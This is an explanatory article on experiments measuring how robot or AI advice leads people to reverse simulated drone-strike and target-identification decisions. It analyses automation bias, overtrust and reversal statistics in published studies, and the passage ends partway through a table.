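# Experiments in which people reverse simulated kill decisions on AI advice

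## How experiments measure the pull of AI advice on a decision to use force

A small group of experiments, nearly all published since 2023, examines how a machine's advice affects people's simulated decisions to use force. The participant looks at an image and decides whether the target in it is hostile, or whether to strike it. A robot, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gives an opinion, and the participant can keep or change the first answer. Psychologists, roboticists and political scientists have run versions of this with students, members of the public, military cadets and soldiers. The results varied, with people in some samples usually giving way to bad advice and people in others reluctant to take a machine's advice at all.

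Militaries already use advisory software, usually called a decision-support system, that gives a human decision-maker information or recommendations to accept or reject. Israel's military has used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. The US military's Maven Smart System combines computer vision with other data to help identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with only twenty people, performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. In March 2026, less than two weeks into the American campaign against Iran, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools were doing in seconds work that used to take hours or days. American forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets. Cooper added that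 humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

That assurance holds only if the human catches the machine's errors. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that placing a person in front of a machine does not by itself remove the risk, because the person may leave the judgement to the machine along with the work. Speed makes checking harder still, as critics argued at a Washington hearing in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But overriding the machine can also increase the risk. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely.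 The human is therefore a safeguard only if they can tell good advice from bad, which an experiment can measure.

### The advice-then-revise design

In each round of a typical experiment, the participant sees an aircraft for ten seconds and answers "enemy" or "friendly". The participant then sees the adviser's answer and answers again. The researcher knows what the aircraft is and has already chosen the adviser's answer, usually at random. The record of each round therefore includes the aircraft's true identity, the advice, and the participant's answers before and after seeing it.

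Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge. It is also the usual design in civilian research on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 had participants answer before and after seeing the advice, while four showed the advice together with the question (some did both). Two experiments applied the before-and-after design to questions of force. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants decided on simulated drone strikes alongside a robot whose advice was random.

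To measure how AI advice affects a decision, researchers need to know what the participant would have answered without it. If a participant sees the image and the advice together and gives the same answer as the adviser, the advice may have determined that answer, or the participant may have thought so anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore assumes that the researcher has the person's own prediction from before the advice. The researcher can then compare the final decisions with what the person would have achieved alone, what the AI would have achieved alone, and the best possible combination of the two. When the adviser agrees with the first answer, a participant who keeps it may be relying on the advice or ignoring it, so researchers can't infer reliance from that round, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes.

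Two easily confused rates summarise how often participants change their minds after hearing advice. The reversal rate is the share of rounds with a disagreeing adviser in which the participant switches to the opposite answer. The switching rate is the share of all advised rounds in which the participant changes their answer, including rounds in which the adviser agreed and the participant had little reason to change. If the adviser disagrees in 40 of 100 rounds, and the participant reverses in half of those and never changes an answer when the adviser agrees, the reversal rate is 50% but the switching rate is 20%.

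The design has limitations. People who commit to an answer first may be harder to sway than an operator who sees the AI's output straight away. Holbrook and colleagues list deliberating before seeing the advice as one possible remedy for following it too readily. Asking the same question twice could have the opposite effect, because people may take the repetition as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The design also detects only people who act on bad advice, not those who miss a threat because the AI didn't flag it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study of cadets.

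### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and overtrust

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. It leads to errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of rejecting an algorithm's advice when the evidence favours following it.

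Air defence offers an example of people trusting a machine too much and one of people trusting it too little. In 2003 two accidents with Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification, and partly to operators' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to the cadet study, the ship's AEGIS combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) attribute much of the difference between the two weapons to the organisations using them, because the Army ran Patriot with a bias towards the system and the Navy ran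 AEGIS with a bias towards the human.

Roboticists tend to speak of overtrust, meaning trust in a robot or AI beyond its competence. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues explain that a person may overtrust a robot by underestimating the chance that its recommendation is faulty or the harm that following it could do. Because trust is an attitude, researchers in these experiments infer it from behaviour and count a participant who follows bad advice as overtrusting. This inference can be wrong because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

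All three faults are judged against the standard of appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Because there are only two possible answers, when the participant and the adviser disagree, exactly one of them is right. The participant then either reverses the decision or keeps it, so there are four possible outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* gives these outcomes neutral names, while Kahn and colleagues use blunter ones for the cadets.

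| First answer | Advice | Participant | Name in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* | Label in the cadet study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Reverses | Over-reliance | Automation bias |
| Right | Wrong | Holds firm | Correct self-reliance | Correct reject |
| Wrong | Right | Reverses | Correct AI reliance | Correct use |
| Wrong | Right | Holds firm | Incorrect self-reliance | Algorithm aversion |

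The labels in the last column need some care. Bias is a matter of relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and a single round cannot establish that, because a sensible person with a good adviser will sometimes follow it into a mistake. A little probability makes the point exact. Let *p* be the participant's initial accuracy (the share of first answers that are correct), let *a* be the adviser's accuracy, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the first answer is the right one is

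$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

This is above one half exactly when *p* is greater than *a*. Someone with nothing else to go on should therefore hold firm against a less accurate adviser and give way to a more accurate one. Take a participant who is right 70% of the time. Against an adviser who is right 90% of the time, the participant's first answer is correct in only about 21% of disagreements. Always reversing would be the best policy, and it would still mean following wrong advice in one disagreement out of five. Against an adviser that guesses at random, the first answer is correct in 70% of disagreements, and reversing loses accuracy on average. (People who can tell their guesses from their solid answers may do better than either fixed policy when the adviser is any good, by giving up only the guesses.)

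### Why counting changed answers is not enough

In an invented case, two analysts, Ruiz and Okafor, each classify 100 vehicles as military or civilian, and each gets 70 right at the first attempt. Their adviser also gets 70 right. It agrees with each analyst on 60 vehicles, and the analyst and adviser are both right on 50 of these and both wrong on 10. It disagrees with each analyst on the other 40, where the analyst is right on 20 and the adviser is right on 20.

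Both analysts change 20 answers, so both have a reversal rate of 50% and a switching rate of 20%. Ruiz uses the adviser perfectly, changing the 20 answers that were wrong, and finishes with 90 correct. Okafor changes the 20 that were right, following the adviser every time it was wrong and refusing it every time it was right, and finishes with 50. A third analyst who tossed a coin at each disagreement would also change about 20 answers, but would finish near the starting score of 70.

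A researcher has to split the disagreements by who was right to tell the three apart. Relative self-reliance is the percentage of right first answers that the person kept when the advice was wrong. Relative AI reliance is the percentage of wrong first answers that the person reversed when the advice was right. Ruiz scores 100% on both, Okafor 0% on both, and the coin-tosser about 50%. Raees and Papangelis thought the split important enough to exclude from their review any study that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching.

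Even the full breakdown doesn't show whether participants reversed their decisions because the advice came from a machine, since people also defer to human colleagues. To separate automation bias from ordinary deference to a second opinion, an experiment has to give some participants the same advice from a human.

### History: research before 2020

Research on automation bias developed in the 1990s through studies of cockpits, largely by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, and the researchers warned them that the aid could err but the gauges could not. The aid failed to announce six events, and students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for students without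 it. It also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, of which students followed an average of 3.92. The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was usually right. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the work as a warning about modern cockpit design. In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, neither a second crew member nor an on-screen reminder to verify reduced the number of wrong instructions followed, but teaching students about the two kinds of error beforehand did. In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings extended the argument to time-critical military systems, including missile control, where operators have little time to look for evidence against the computer's solution.

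In 2016 Robinette, Li and Allen, with Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner, tested whether people would follow a robot during a simulated fire. An "Emergency Guide Robot" first led 26 participants to a conference room, navigating badly for half of them. Then smoke filled the hallway and an alarm went off. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway through which everyone had come in, and all 26 followed it. Robinette had expected people to abandon a robot that had already failed them, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Trust is only one explanation for the result. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists others that the researchers raised: participants may have sensed that the danger was not real, followed out of politeness, or believed that the experiment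 required it.

Neither the simulator study nor the staged fire could show how often advice changes a person's decision about killing. Participants did not answer before the machine gave its advice, so the researchers could compare groups or count how many people followed the advice, but could not observe an individual changing their mind. The stakes were performance on a task in the simulator study and the participant's own safety in the staged fire, and neither experiment compared the machine with a human giving the same advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that the wider literature relied on fairly small American samples and rarely looked at military uses. Holbrook and colleagues observed in 2024 that research on overtrust had mostly dealt with benign decisions.

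## The simulated drone strike: the task and how often people reversed

In 2024 Holbrook and colleagues, including Alan Wagner of the staged-fire study, published two experiments that filled part of this gap. Participants played the operator of an armed drone and changed their answer in most cases where the robot contradicted it. The experiments still had no human adviser for comparison.

### One trial, step by step

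The drone flew itself to 12 destinations, and each destination was one trial. Participants knew that violent enemies, such as members of ISIS, occupied some destinations and that civilian allies occupied the others. At each one, eight greyscale aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 650 milliseconds each, with no pause between them. Four carried a checkmark, meaning "enemy", and four carried a tilde, meaning "ally". One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

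The task tested memory, because nothing about the buildings showed who was inside, and a participant who had missed the symbol could only guess. The photograph that reappeared always came from the third to sixth places in the series, which removed people's usual advantage in remembering the first and last items of a list. Holbrook and colleagues used pilot tests to set the difficulty so that participants would have some confidence in their own answers but still have a reason to listen to the robot.

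With the unmarked photograph on the screen, the trial went as follows:

1. The participant answered "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The robot agreed or disagreed.
3. The participant answered "enemy" or "ally" again, and gave a second confidence rating.
4. The robot commented on the second answer. If the participant had held out against it, it repeated its objection with a line such as "I still think these are allies". If the participant had come round, it thanked them or said that it agreed.
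5. The participant fired the missile or withdrew. Firing set off an animation of the site exploding.

The robot's "random" advice followed a fixed schedule. It agreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials and contradicted it in the other half, whatever that answer was. Because the photographs came in random order, the schedule was unrelated to whether the participant was right. The robot was therefore right half the time on average, however accurate the participant was.

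### The briefing, and what participants could have known

Before the first trial, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians (including children), a drone firing a missile, and the devastation after a strike. In the scenario, sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians by refusing to fire and had to identify each target correctly. In questionnaires and debriefing interviews, participants reported that they had taken the task seriously.

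The robot introduced itself as a partner that would give an independent assessment. It told participants that it could process this kind of image, that it could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were theirs. Only the first of these claims was false. In the laboratory the robot turned towards the photographs as if to look at them, but it had no software for analysing images. Before the main task, participants did a practice trial in which the robot always agreed with them, which may have partly offset the warning that it could make mistakes.

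Nobody learned during the session whether any answer had been correct. Holbrook and colleagues wanted to model decisions whose outcome is unknown when people make them, and the lack of feedback meant that participants could never watch the robot fail. They could, however, notice how often it disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues remark that one might have expected people to write off an adviser that contradicted them half the time, and a little probability shows how far that reasoning could have taken them. Let *p* again be the participant's accuracy and *a* the adviser's, with independent mistakes. The two then agree with probability

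$$pa+(1-p)(1-a)$$

If *p* is above one half, this equals one half only when *a* is also one half. So, given enough trials, someone who knew that their own answers were better than chance could have worked out without any feedback that the robot's were not.

Twelve trials gave participants only weak evidence that the robot was incompetent. A student who is right 72% of the time, about the average in the laboratory, would disagree with a good robot that is right 90% of the time in about a third of trials. By luck alone, they would disagree in six or more of 12 trials in roughly one session in six. Participants who felt that they were only guessing had even less to go on, because a guesser agrees with any adviser half the time. Participants did overtrust the robot in the sense used here, since it had no competence, but their mistake lay mostly in what they assumed about it at the outset.

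### How often people reversed

The first experiment took place in a laboratory at the University of California, Merced. The researchers had planned for 100 students but had time to recruit 145, and they dropped ten sessions because of technical faults. The remaining 135 participants were undergraduates working for course credit. Their average age was 21, and 78.5% were women. About half sat across from a life-size humanoid robot, and the others saw the same robot projected at the same height.

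The second experiment ran online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42 and who received $4.50 each. Each saw one of three virtual robots, ranging from the humanoid to a box that gave its advice as text. The researchers kept only participants who said they had taken the task seriously. They registered the plans for both experiments in advance.

| | Experiment 1 (laboratory) | Experiment 2 (online) |
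|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Robot disagreed: participant reversed the identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Robot disagreed: final strike decision went against the first identification | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Robot agreed: participant kept the identification | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of the second identification when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

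The robot's appearance made little difference to these rates. The switching rates were about 30% in the laboratory and 35% online. They were much lower than the reversal rates because they count every trial, and the robot disagreed in only half of them.

The trials in which the robot agreed help to rule out the possibility that people changed their minds just because they were asked twice, since almost nobody did so in those trials. They are not a perfect control, because agreement reassures people and neither experiment had participants answer twice without advice in between. The laboratory figures, 1.2% of answers changed after the robot agreed and 58.3% after it disagreed, therefore compare the effects of agreement and disagreement. How often participants would have changed their answers without advice is unknown.

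The figures for the strike decision use a slightly different comparison, because participants made only one decision about whether to fire, at the end of the trial. Holbrook and colleagues counted a reversal when someone fired after first answering "ally", or withdrew after first answering "enemy". Some of those who withdrew may never have intended to fire. The robot had also spoken again by then, except in the online condition where it only displayed text, so most participants who had resisted once had to resist again.

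In the laboratory, the reversal rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for the strike than for the identification, or about 29 extra cases out of 810. Either the second objection or a reluctance to fire could explain the difference. Online, the two rates were nearly the same. People did not become noticeably harder to sway in either experiment when the question changed from what the target was to whether to kill the people there.

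### Two-thirds of cases, not two-thirds of people

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), opens by stating that "about two-thirds of people" let a robot change their minds when it disagreed. It later says that participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, which is correct because the percentages count cases of disagreement, and each participant contributed six.

Online, that makes 2,538 disagreements and about 1,700 reversals, or about four reversals per person. That average could arise in many ways. For example, every participant might have reversed four times out of six, or two-thirds might have reversed every time while the rest never did. The published rates do not distinguish between these cases. The difference would matter to a military, which could screen out operators who always defer but would have to change the procedure if everyone were persuadable.

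The average reversal rate sets a lower limit on the share of people who gave way at least once, because nobody can reverse in more than all of their disagreements. So at least two-thirds of the online participants let the robot change their minds at some point. The true share is probably much higher, so the press release understates how many people the robot swayed. If everyone had the same 67.3% chance of reversing at each disagreement, only about one person in 800 would get through all six without giving way. Real people differ in stubbornness, so presumably more than that held out.

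Other headline figures in this area count people. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* covers a later virtual-reality study led from UC Merced, in which nearly three out of five participants followed a robot into danger after watching it lose its way. That figure can't be compared directly with the two-thirds from the drone study, which is not a share of participants.

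### Strikes called off and strikes ordered

Participants sometimes switched from "enemy" to "ally" and withdrew, and sometimes switched from "ally" to "enemy" and fired. In both experiments, they gave up "enemy" answers more readily than "ally" answers.

Holbrook and colleagues estimated the difference with a statistical model that accounts for some people reversing more readily than others. The model's coefficients imply that the odds of reversing an identification were about 1.6 times as high after a first answer of "enemy" as after "ally" in both experiments. For the strike decision, the odds were 2.1 times as high in the laboratory and 2.3 times as high online.

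If half of the first answers were "enemy", the odds would translate into rough percentages as follows. In the laboratory, students would have abandoned about 64% of their "enemy" identifications and 52% of their "ally" ones when contradicted. Online, the figures would be about 72% and 62%. The gap would be wider for the strike decision in the laboratory, where people would have withdrawn after about 71% of contradicted "enemy" answers and fired after 53% of contradicted "ally" answers.

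Bad advice therefore led people to cancel strikes more readily than to launch them. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were engaged and reluctant to simulate killing, and suggest that people in real situations might be less susceptible to bad advice to harm than to bad advice to hold back. The identification figures support this better than the strike figures. The model for the strike decision covers every trial, including those where the robot agreed, so a participant who answered "enemy", heard the robot agree and was still unwilling to fire would widen the gap without having followed any advice. The identification model mostly avoids this problem because very few people changed an identification after the robot agreed.

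Nothing in the briefing justified the reluctance. In the simulation, sparing an enemy led to civilian deaths, just as bombing allies did, but participants did not treat the two errors as equal.

It offered little protection, though. By these rough estimates, the robot's objection still led people who had first taken a site to be full of civilians to fire on it slightly more than half the time. Most of those first answers were presumably right, since most first answers were right overall.

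### What reversing did to accuracy

Because the robot's objections carried no information, a participant's best policy was to ignore them. Suppose that a participant reverses a share *r* of their answers when the robot disagrees, without any sense of which ones are wrong. With initial accuracy *p*, their accuracy in those trials becomes

$$p(1-r)+(1-p)r$$

The first term counts the correct answers they keep, and the second counts the wrong answers they happen to fix. The table gives the result for several policies, with the reported figures at the bottom.

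| Policy when the robot disagrees | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every first answer | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Toss a coin each time | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Reverse at the observed rate, whether right or wrong | 46.3% | 44.8% |
| Reverse every first answer | 27.9% | 35.0% |
| Reported accuracy | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Listening to the robot lowered the laboratory students' accuracy by 18.3 percentage points, to only slightly better than a coin toss. That was still above the 46.3% they would have scored by reversing answers indiscriminately, so they had some sense of which answers to give up.

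Of every 100 answers that the AI contradicted, about 72 were right and 28 wrong. Participants reversed 58 and finished with 54 right. These totals imply that they reversed about 38 of the 72 right answers (53%) and 20 of the 28 wrong ones (71%). This fits the statistical model, in which the odds of reversing were about 2.3 times as high when the first answer was wrong. Participants were also less confident in the answers they reversed than in those they kept.

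Even so, the robot's objections led the students to make nearly two new mistakes for every one they corrected. This is to be expected when most of the answers the robot contradicts are right. Random objections would help only participants who were very good at spotting their own mistakes.

This loss applies only to the trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half of the trials, the robot agreed, participants kept nearly all their answers, and accuracy in the laboratory stayed at about 71.6%. Averaging the two halves gives about 63%, so the students' overall loss was nine percentage points, half of what they lost when the robot disagreed. The UC Merced press release says that first choices were right about 70% of the time but that final choices "fell to about 50%", and Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reprinted the line. A reader would naturally take these figures as participants'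 accuracy over the whole task.

Both numbers depend on how often the robot disagreed, which the researchers chose, so neither is a general measure of the harm done by bad advice. If the robot had contradicted these students in only one trial out of ten, and they had given way just as often when it did, their results would have dropped by about two points overall.

### A figure that does not add up

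The accuracy reported for the online experiment is harder to accept. If participants had reversed 67.3% of their answers regardless of whether they were right, they would have ended up correct in about 45% of the contradicted trials. The reported figure is 41.3%, which, by the same calculation as before, would mean they reversed about 70% of their correct answers but only 62% of their wrong ones.

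But Holbrook and colleagues report that online participants, like the students, were less likely to reverse when their first answer was correct. In their model, the odds of reversing a wrong answer were about twice the odds of reversing a right one. If so, accuracy when the AI disagreed should have been about 52%.

It is not credible that the contradicted trials were easier than the rest by enough to explain the figures. More accurate first answers in those trials would have given participants more to lose, but they would have to have been right about 85% of the time when the robot was about to disagree and only about 45% of the time when it was about to agree. Participants gave those answers before the robot spoke, and the photographs came in random order. Chance is not a good explanation either, because there were more than 2,500 contradicted answers.

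The article does not explain the mismatch. Holbrook and colleagues have placed their data in a public archive, and a recount of online reversals, split by whether the first answer was right, would settle it. If final accuracy under disagreement was 41.3%, participants lost 23.7 points, did worse than chance, and were right in about 53% of all trials. If it was 52%, they lost 13 points, stayed just above chance, and were right in about 58% of all trials. The laboratory figure of 53.8% is safer to cite for lost accuracy. The online reversal rate of 67.3% does not depend on who was right, so the mismatch gives no particular reason to doubt it.

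## Why participants gave way to the robot

Participants might have reversed their decisions because the robot was physically in the room, because it looked and talked like a person, because they believed it was good at the task, or because they felt pressure to go along with it. Holbrook and colleagues randomly varied the robot's body and manner, and asked participants afterwards how intelligent they had found it. The researchers did not directly measure pressure to conform, so they had to infer its role from the other results.

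### The robot's body

In the drone study, the 66 students who sat across from the robot and the 69 who saw a projection of it reversed their identifications and strike decisions at statistically indistinguishable rates. Earlier research had given some reason to expect more obedience to a physical robot. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which a robot suggested odd actions, such as throwing books into the trash, and people complied more often when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on a screen.

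The size of any difference is harder to read, because the notes to the published regression tables seem to describe the coding wrongly. According to those notes, the models predict reversal, with 1 for a reversed answer and 0 for a repeated one. Taken literally, the laboratory coefficients would mean that students reversed about 98% of correct "ally" answers after the projected robot disagreed and 21% after it agreed. The reported rates for all answers are 58.3% and 1.2%. The coefficients fit these rates if the software instead predicted *repeating* an answer and attached each coefficient to the category coded 0, as some statistical packages do by default. The signs then match what the article's text says. (The separate models of confidence do follow the printed coding.)

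On this reading, the odds of reversing were about 1.25 times as high with the physical robot as with the projection, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 2.1. At the upper end of that interval, the reversal rate would be roughly 17 percentage points higher with the physical robot. The experiment found no sign that a physical body affects reversals, but with 135 people it could not rule out a fairly large effect.

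### Looking and talking like a person

Holbrook and colleagues suspected that their humanoid was so lifelike, even as a projection, that it had masked any effect of physical presence. The online experiment therefore varied anthropomorphism, or how human-like the machine was. One group saw the animated humanoid. A second saw a box with cameras that spoke the same lines in the same voice. A third saw the same box, which introduced the task aloud but then gave its advice only as text.

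| Online robot | Reversal rate (identification) | Rated human-likeness (1 to 5) | Rated intelligence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Talking box | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Text-only box | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

The humanoid's advantage over the text-only box was about 25 extra reversals in 876 disagreements. The talking box, which had no face or body, did at least as well as the humanoid, so any small benefit probably came from the conversation.

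Even that benefit is uncertain. Holbrook and colleagues report that the two talking robots had a statistically significant effect on identifications, but they tested whether the gap between agreement and disagreement trials differed from robot to robot (an interaction). With the coding corrected, the differences in the disagreement trials alone are not statistically significant (p = 0.33 for the humanoid and 0.24 for the talking box). The interaction seems to come mainly from the rare trials in which someone changed an answer after the robot had agreed with it, which has little to do with giving way to bad advice.

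The difference was slightly larger for the strike decision. After a disagreement, the odds that participants went against their first answer were about 1.4 times as high with either talking robot as with the text-only box, and both differences were just significant (p = 0.048 and 0.044). But the talking robots had repeated their objection before the strike and the text-only box had not, so persistence would explain the difference just as well as a human-like manner would.

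These results don't fit well with the wider literature. *Talking body*, a study of how people perceive artificial agents, cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies with about 6,000 participants, in which anthropomorphism had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses to robots, including trust. One reason may be that the online experiment barely changed how human the robots seemed. The three robots' average ratings differed by only 0.31 on a five-point scale, and all were below the midpoint.

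Another reason may be that most researchers measure trust by asking participants about it. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 recent studies and found mixed or conditional effects of anthropomorphism, but 24 of the studies measured trust only by what participants said. A friendly face could improve those answers without changing anyone's decisions. It could even reduce obedience. According to Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025), users may prefer personable AI but are more likely to obey AI that sounds robotic.

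Holbrook's laboratory found a clearer effect of humanlike appearance in simulated emergencies, where people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people judge whether a robot suits the job. A box with cameras looks well suited to classifying photographs, while a face and gestures might matter more for negotiating or judging someone's intentions. This would explain why the findings differ, but they proposed it after seeing the results and have not tested it on drone strikes.

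### Belief in the robot's ability

Participants' views of the robot's intelligence were associated with much larger differences. After the last trial, they rated its intelligence on five-point scales such as "incompetent" to "competent". The ratings averaged about 4 in both experiments, although the robot was not analysing the pictures.

Participants who rated the robot more highly had reversed their identifications more often. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of reversal in the laboratory and 1.9 times online. In the laboratory, a student whose rating was one standard deviation above average would reverse about 71% of contradicted answers, compared with about 45% for a student one standard deviation below. Online, the figures would be about 79% and 52%. Changing the robot's appearance and manner changed the reversal rate by less than four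 percentage points.

In the online experiment, participants also rated the robot's ability and their own at this task specifically, on a scale from 1 ("terrible") through 3 ("fair") and 4 ("good") to 5 ("perfect"). They gave the robot 3.78 on average and themselves 2.85. Participants who rated the robot further above themselves were more likely to reverse their identifications, and also their decisions about whether to strike.

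These opinions were not randomly assigned, and participants gave them only after making all their decisions, so the decisions may have partly shaped the opinions. Someone who let the robot change their mind about whom to kill has a motive to judge it competent, and someone who resisted it six times has a motive to judge it incompetent. The ratings of intelligence also correlated with ratings of likeability and safety, so they may partly reflect general goodwill toward the robot. A better test would be to tell some participants that the robot was usually right and others that it was often wrong, then compare their reversal rates.

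The null result for the physical robot is consistent with the explanation. Students rated that robot slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86) but did not follow it measurably more. A difference in ratings that small would predict odds of reversing only about 1.2 times as high, which is close to the estimated 1.25 and too small an effect for the experiment to detect reliably.

The drone participants never learned whether the robot had been right, so good experience with it cannot explain their high opinion of it. They must have brought their confidence with them, taken it from the introduction, or built it on the occasions when the robot agreed with them. In *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021), by contrast, trust grew out of a record of success. The study had 110 people imagine leaving a cat at home with a feeding robot while they went on safari. The robot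 worked perfectly for three weeks, and participants checked on it less and less, before it failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

### Confidence before and after the advice

The table gives participants' average confidence on the 0-to-100 scale, and how it changed after the advice.

| Average confidence | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| All first answers | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| First answers kept despite disagreement | 66.0 | 67.0 |
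| First answers reversed after disagreement | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| Change when the robot agreed and the answer stayed the same | +16.0 | +16.1 |
| Change when the participant resisted the robot | −9.5 | −8.4 |
| Change when the participant reversed | −0.5 | +4.0 |

People gave way more often when they were unsure, but the laboratory confidence ratings for reversed and kept answers overlapped a good deal, with standard deviations of more than 20 points in both groups. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen reversed answer would have had a higher rating than a randomly chosen kept answer about 28% of the time. Some of that overlap must come from people using the scale differently, since one person's 60 may be another's 40.

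The robot's agreement also did some harm that the reversal rates don't measure. Its agreement was no more informative than its disagreement, but it raised participants' confidence in their answers by 16 points, though the answers were no more likely to be right. In a real operation, that extra confidence could make an operator less likely to look again.

### Belief or conformity?

Participants may have followed the robot without believing it, because they deferred to it as an authority, wanted to be polite, hoped to share the blame, or guessed that the researchers expected them to comply. Holbrook and colleagues argue that these motives would apply however competent participants thought the robot was. If these motives were the whole explanation, ratings of the robot's intelligence would not predict who reversed their decisions, but they did. Among students who resisted the robot, those who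 thought it more intelligent also lost more confidence, although this pattern did not appear among online participants. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that participants changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot competent, but allow that other motives may have contributed.

The text-only box provides better evidence for this conclusion than the ratings do, because participants were randomly assigned to see it. During the trials it had no voice to insist on its answer or thank participants for changing theirs, yet they still reversed 65.1% of the answers it contradicted. Most of the effect therefore remained without any politeness or social pressure that the talking robots added. Participants could still have deferred to the box because the researchers had supplied it, a kind of authority present in all three conditions.

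The confidence ratings fit less well. Someone who has no idea which symbol the photograph carried, but believes the robot is right 70% of the time, should be 70% confident after switching to its answer. Confidence went from 48.9 to 48.4 among students who reversed, and rose only to 54 among online participants. Either they gave way without being convinced, or they were rating how well they remembered the photograph, which the robot's opinion could not improve. Holbrook and colleagues interpret the laboratory figure as giving way despite continued doubt about whether the robot was right, and the small online rise as a sign of trust in its ability.

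Online participants who resisted the humanoid lost 10.6 points of confidence, compared with 7.1 for those who resisted the text-only box. Those who gave way to the humanoid gained only 2.6 points, compared with 6.8 for the box. The human-like robot may have made disagreement more uncomfortable without making its advice more convincing, which would be a small sign of social pressure.

Participants may also have given way to the robot because it let them share the blame. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people in danger may lean on a robot partly because it can take some of the responsibility for a bad outcome, and Holbrook's laboratory is now studying when people feel that a robot "in charge" relieves them of responsibility. The drone robot told participants that the final decisions were theirs, which should have made it harder for them to shift responsibility to it. Sharing blame with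 a robot may also be harder than sharing it with a person. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine that performed equally well, and found that people attributed less responsibility to the machine.

Even if belief in the robot's competence explains most of the reversals, participants might have believed a human analyst just as readily. Zhou and colleagues' analysis makes this plausible. People rated machines as less competent than equally capable humans, but across the studies they relied on both about equally, with strong statistical evidence that there was no difference.

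That average may not apply to the drone task, because the task might favour a machine. A computer with a camera could have stored the eight photographs that flashed past, while a human colleague who saw them would have had no obvious advantage over the participant. Participants may therefore have had a better reason to follow a robot than a person, but the experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether participants acted on that reason.

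### When reversing is the sensible choice

Whether participants reasoned badly depends on how accurate they believed the robot and they themselves were. The earlier rule for disagreements applies to believed accuracy as well as true accuracy, so a participant who wants to be right should switch whenever they believe the robot is more accurate than they are on that photograph.

The table shows the chance that a participant's first answer is right when the robot disagrees, assuming the participant and the robot make mistakes independently. If the chance is below 50%, switching is the better choice.

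| Belief in own answer | Robot believed 50% accurate | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 45% | 34% | 12% |
| 65% | 65% | 55% | 44% | 17% |
| 72% | 72% | 63% | 52% | 22% |

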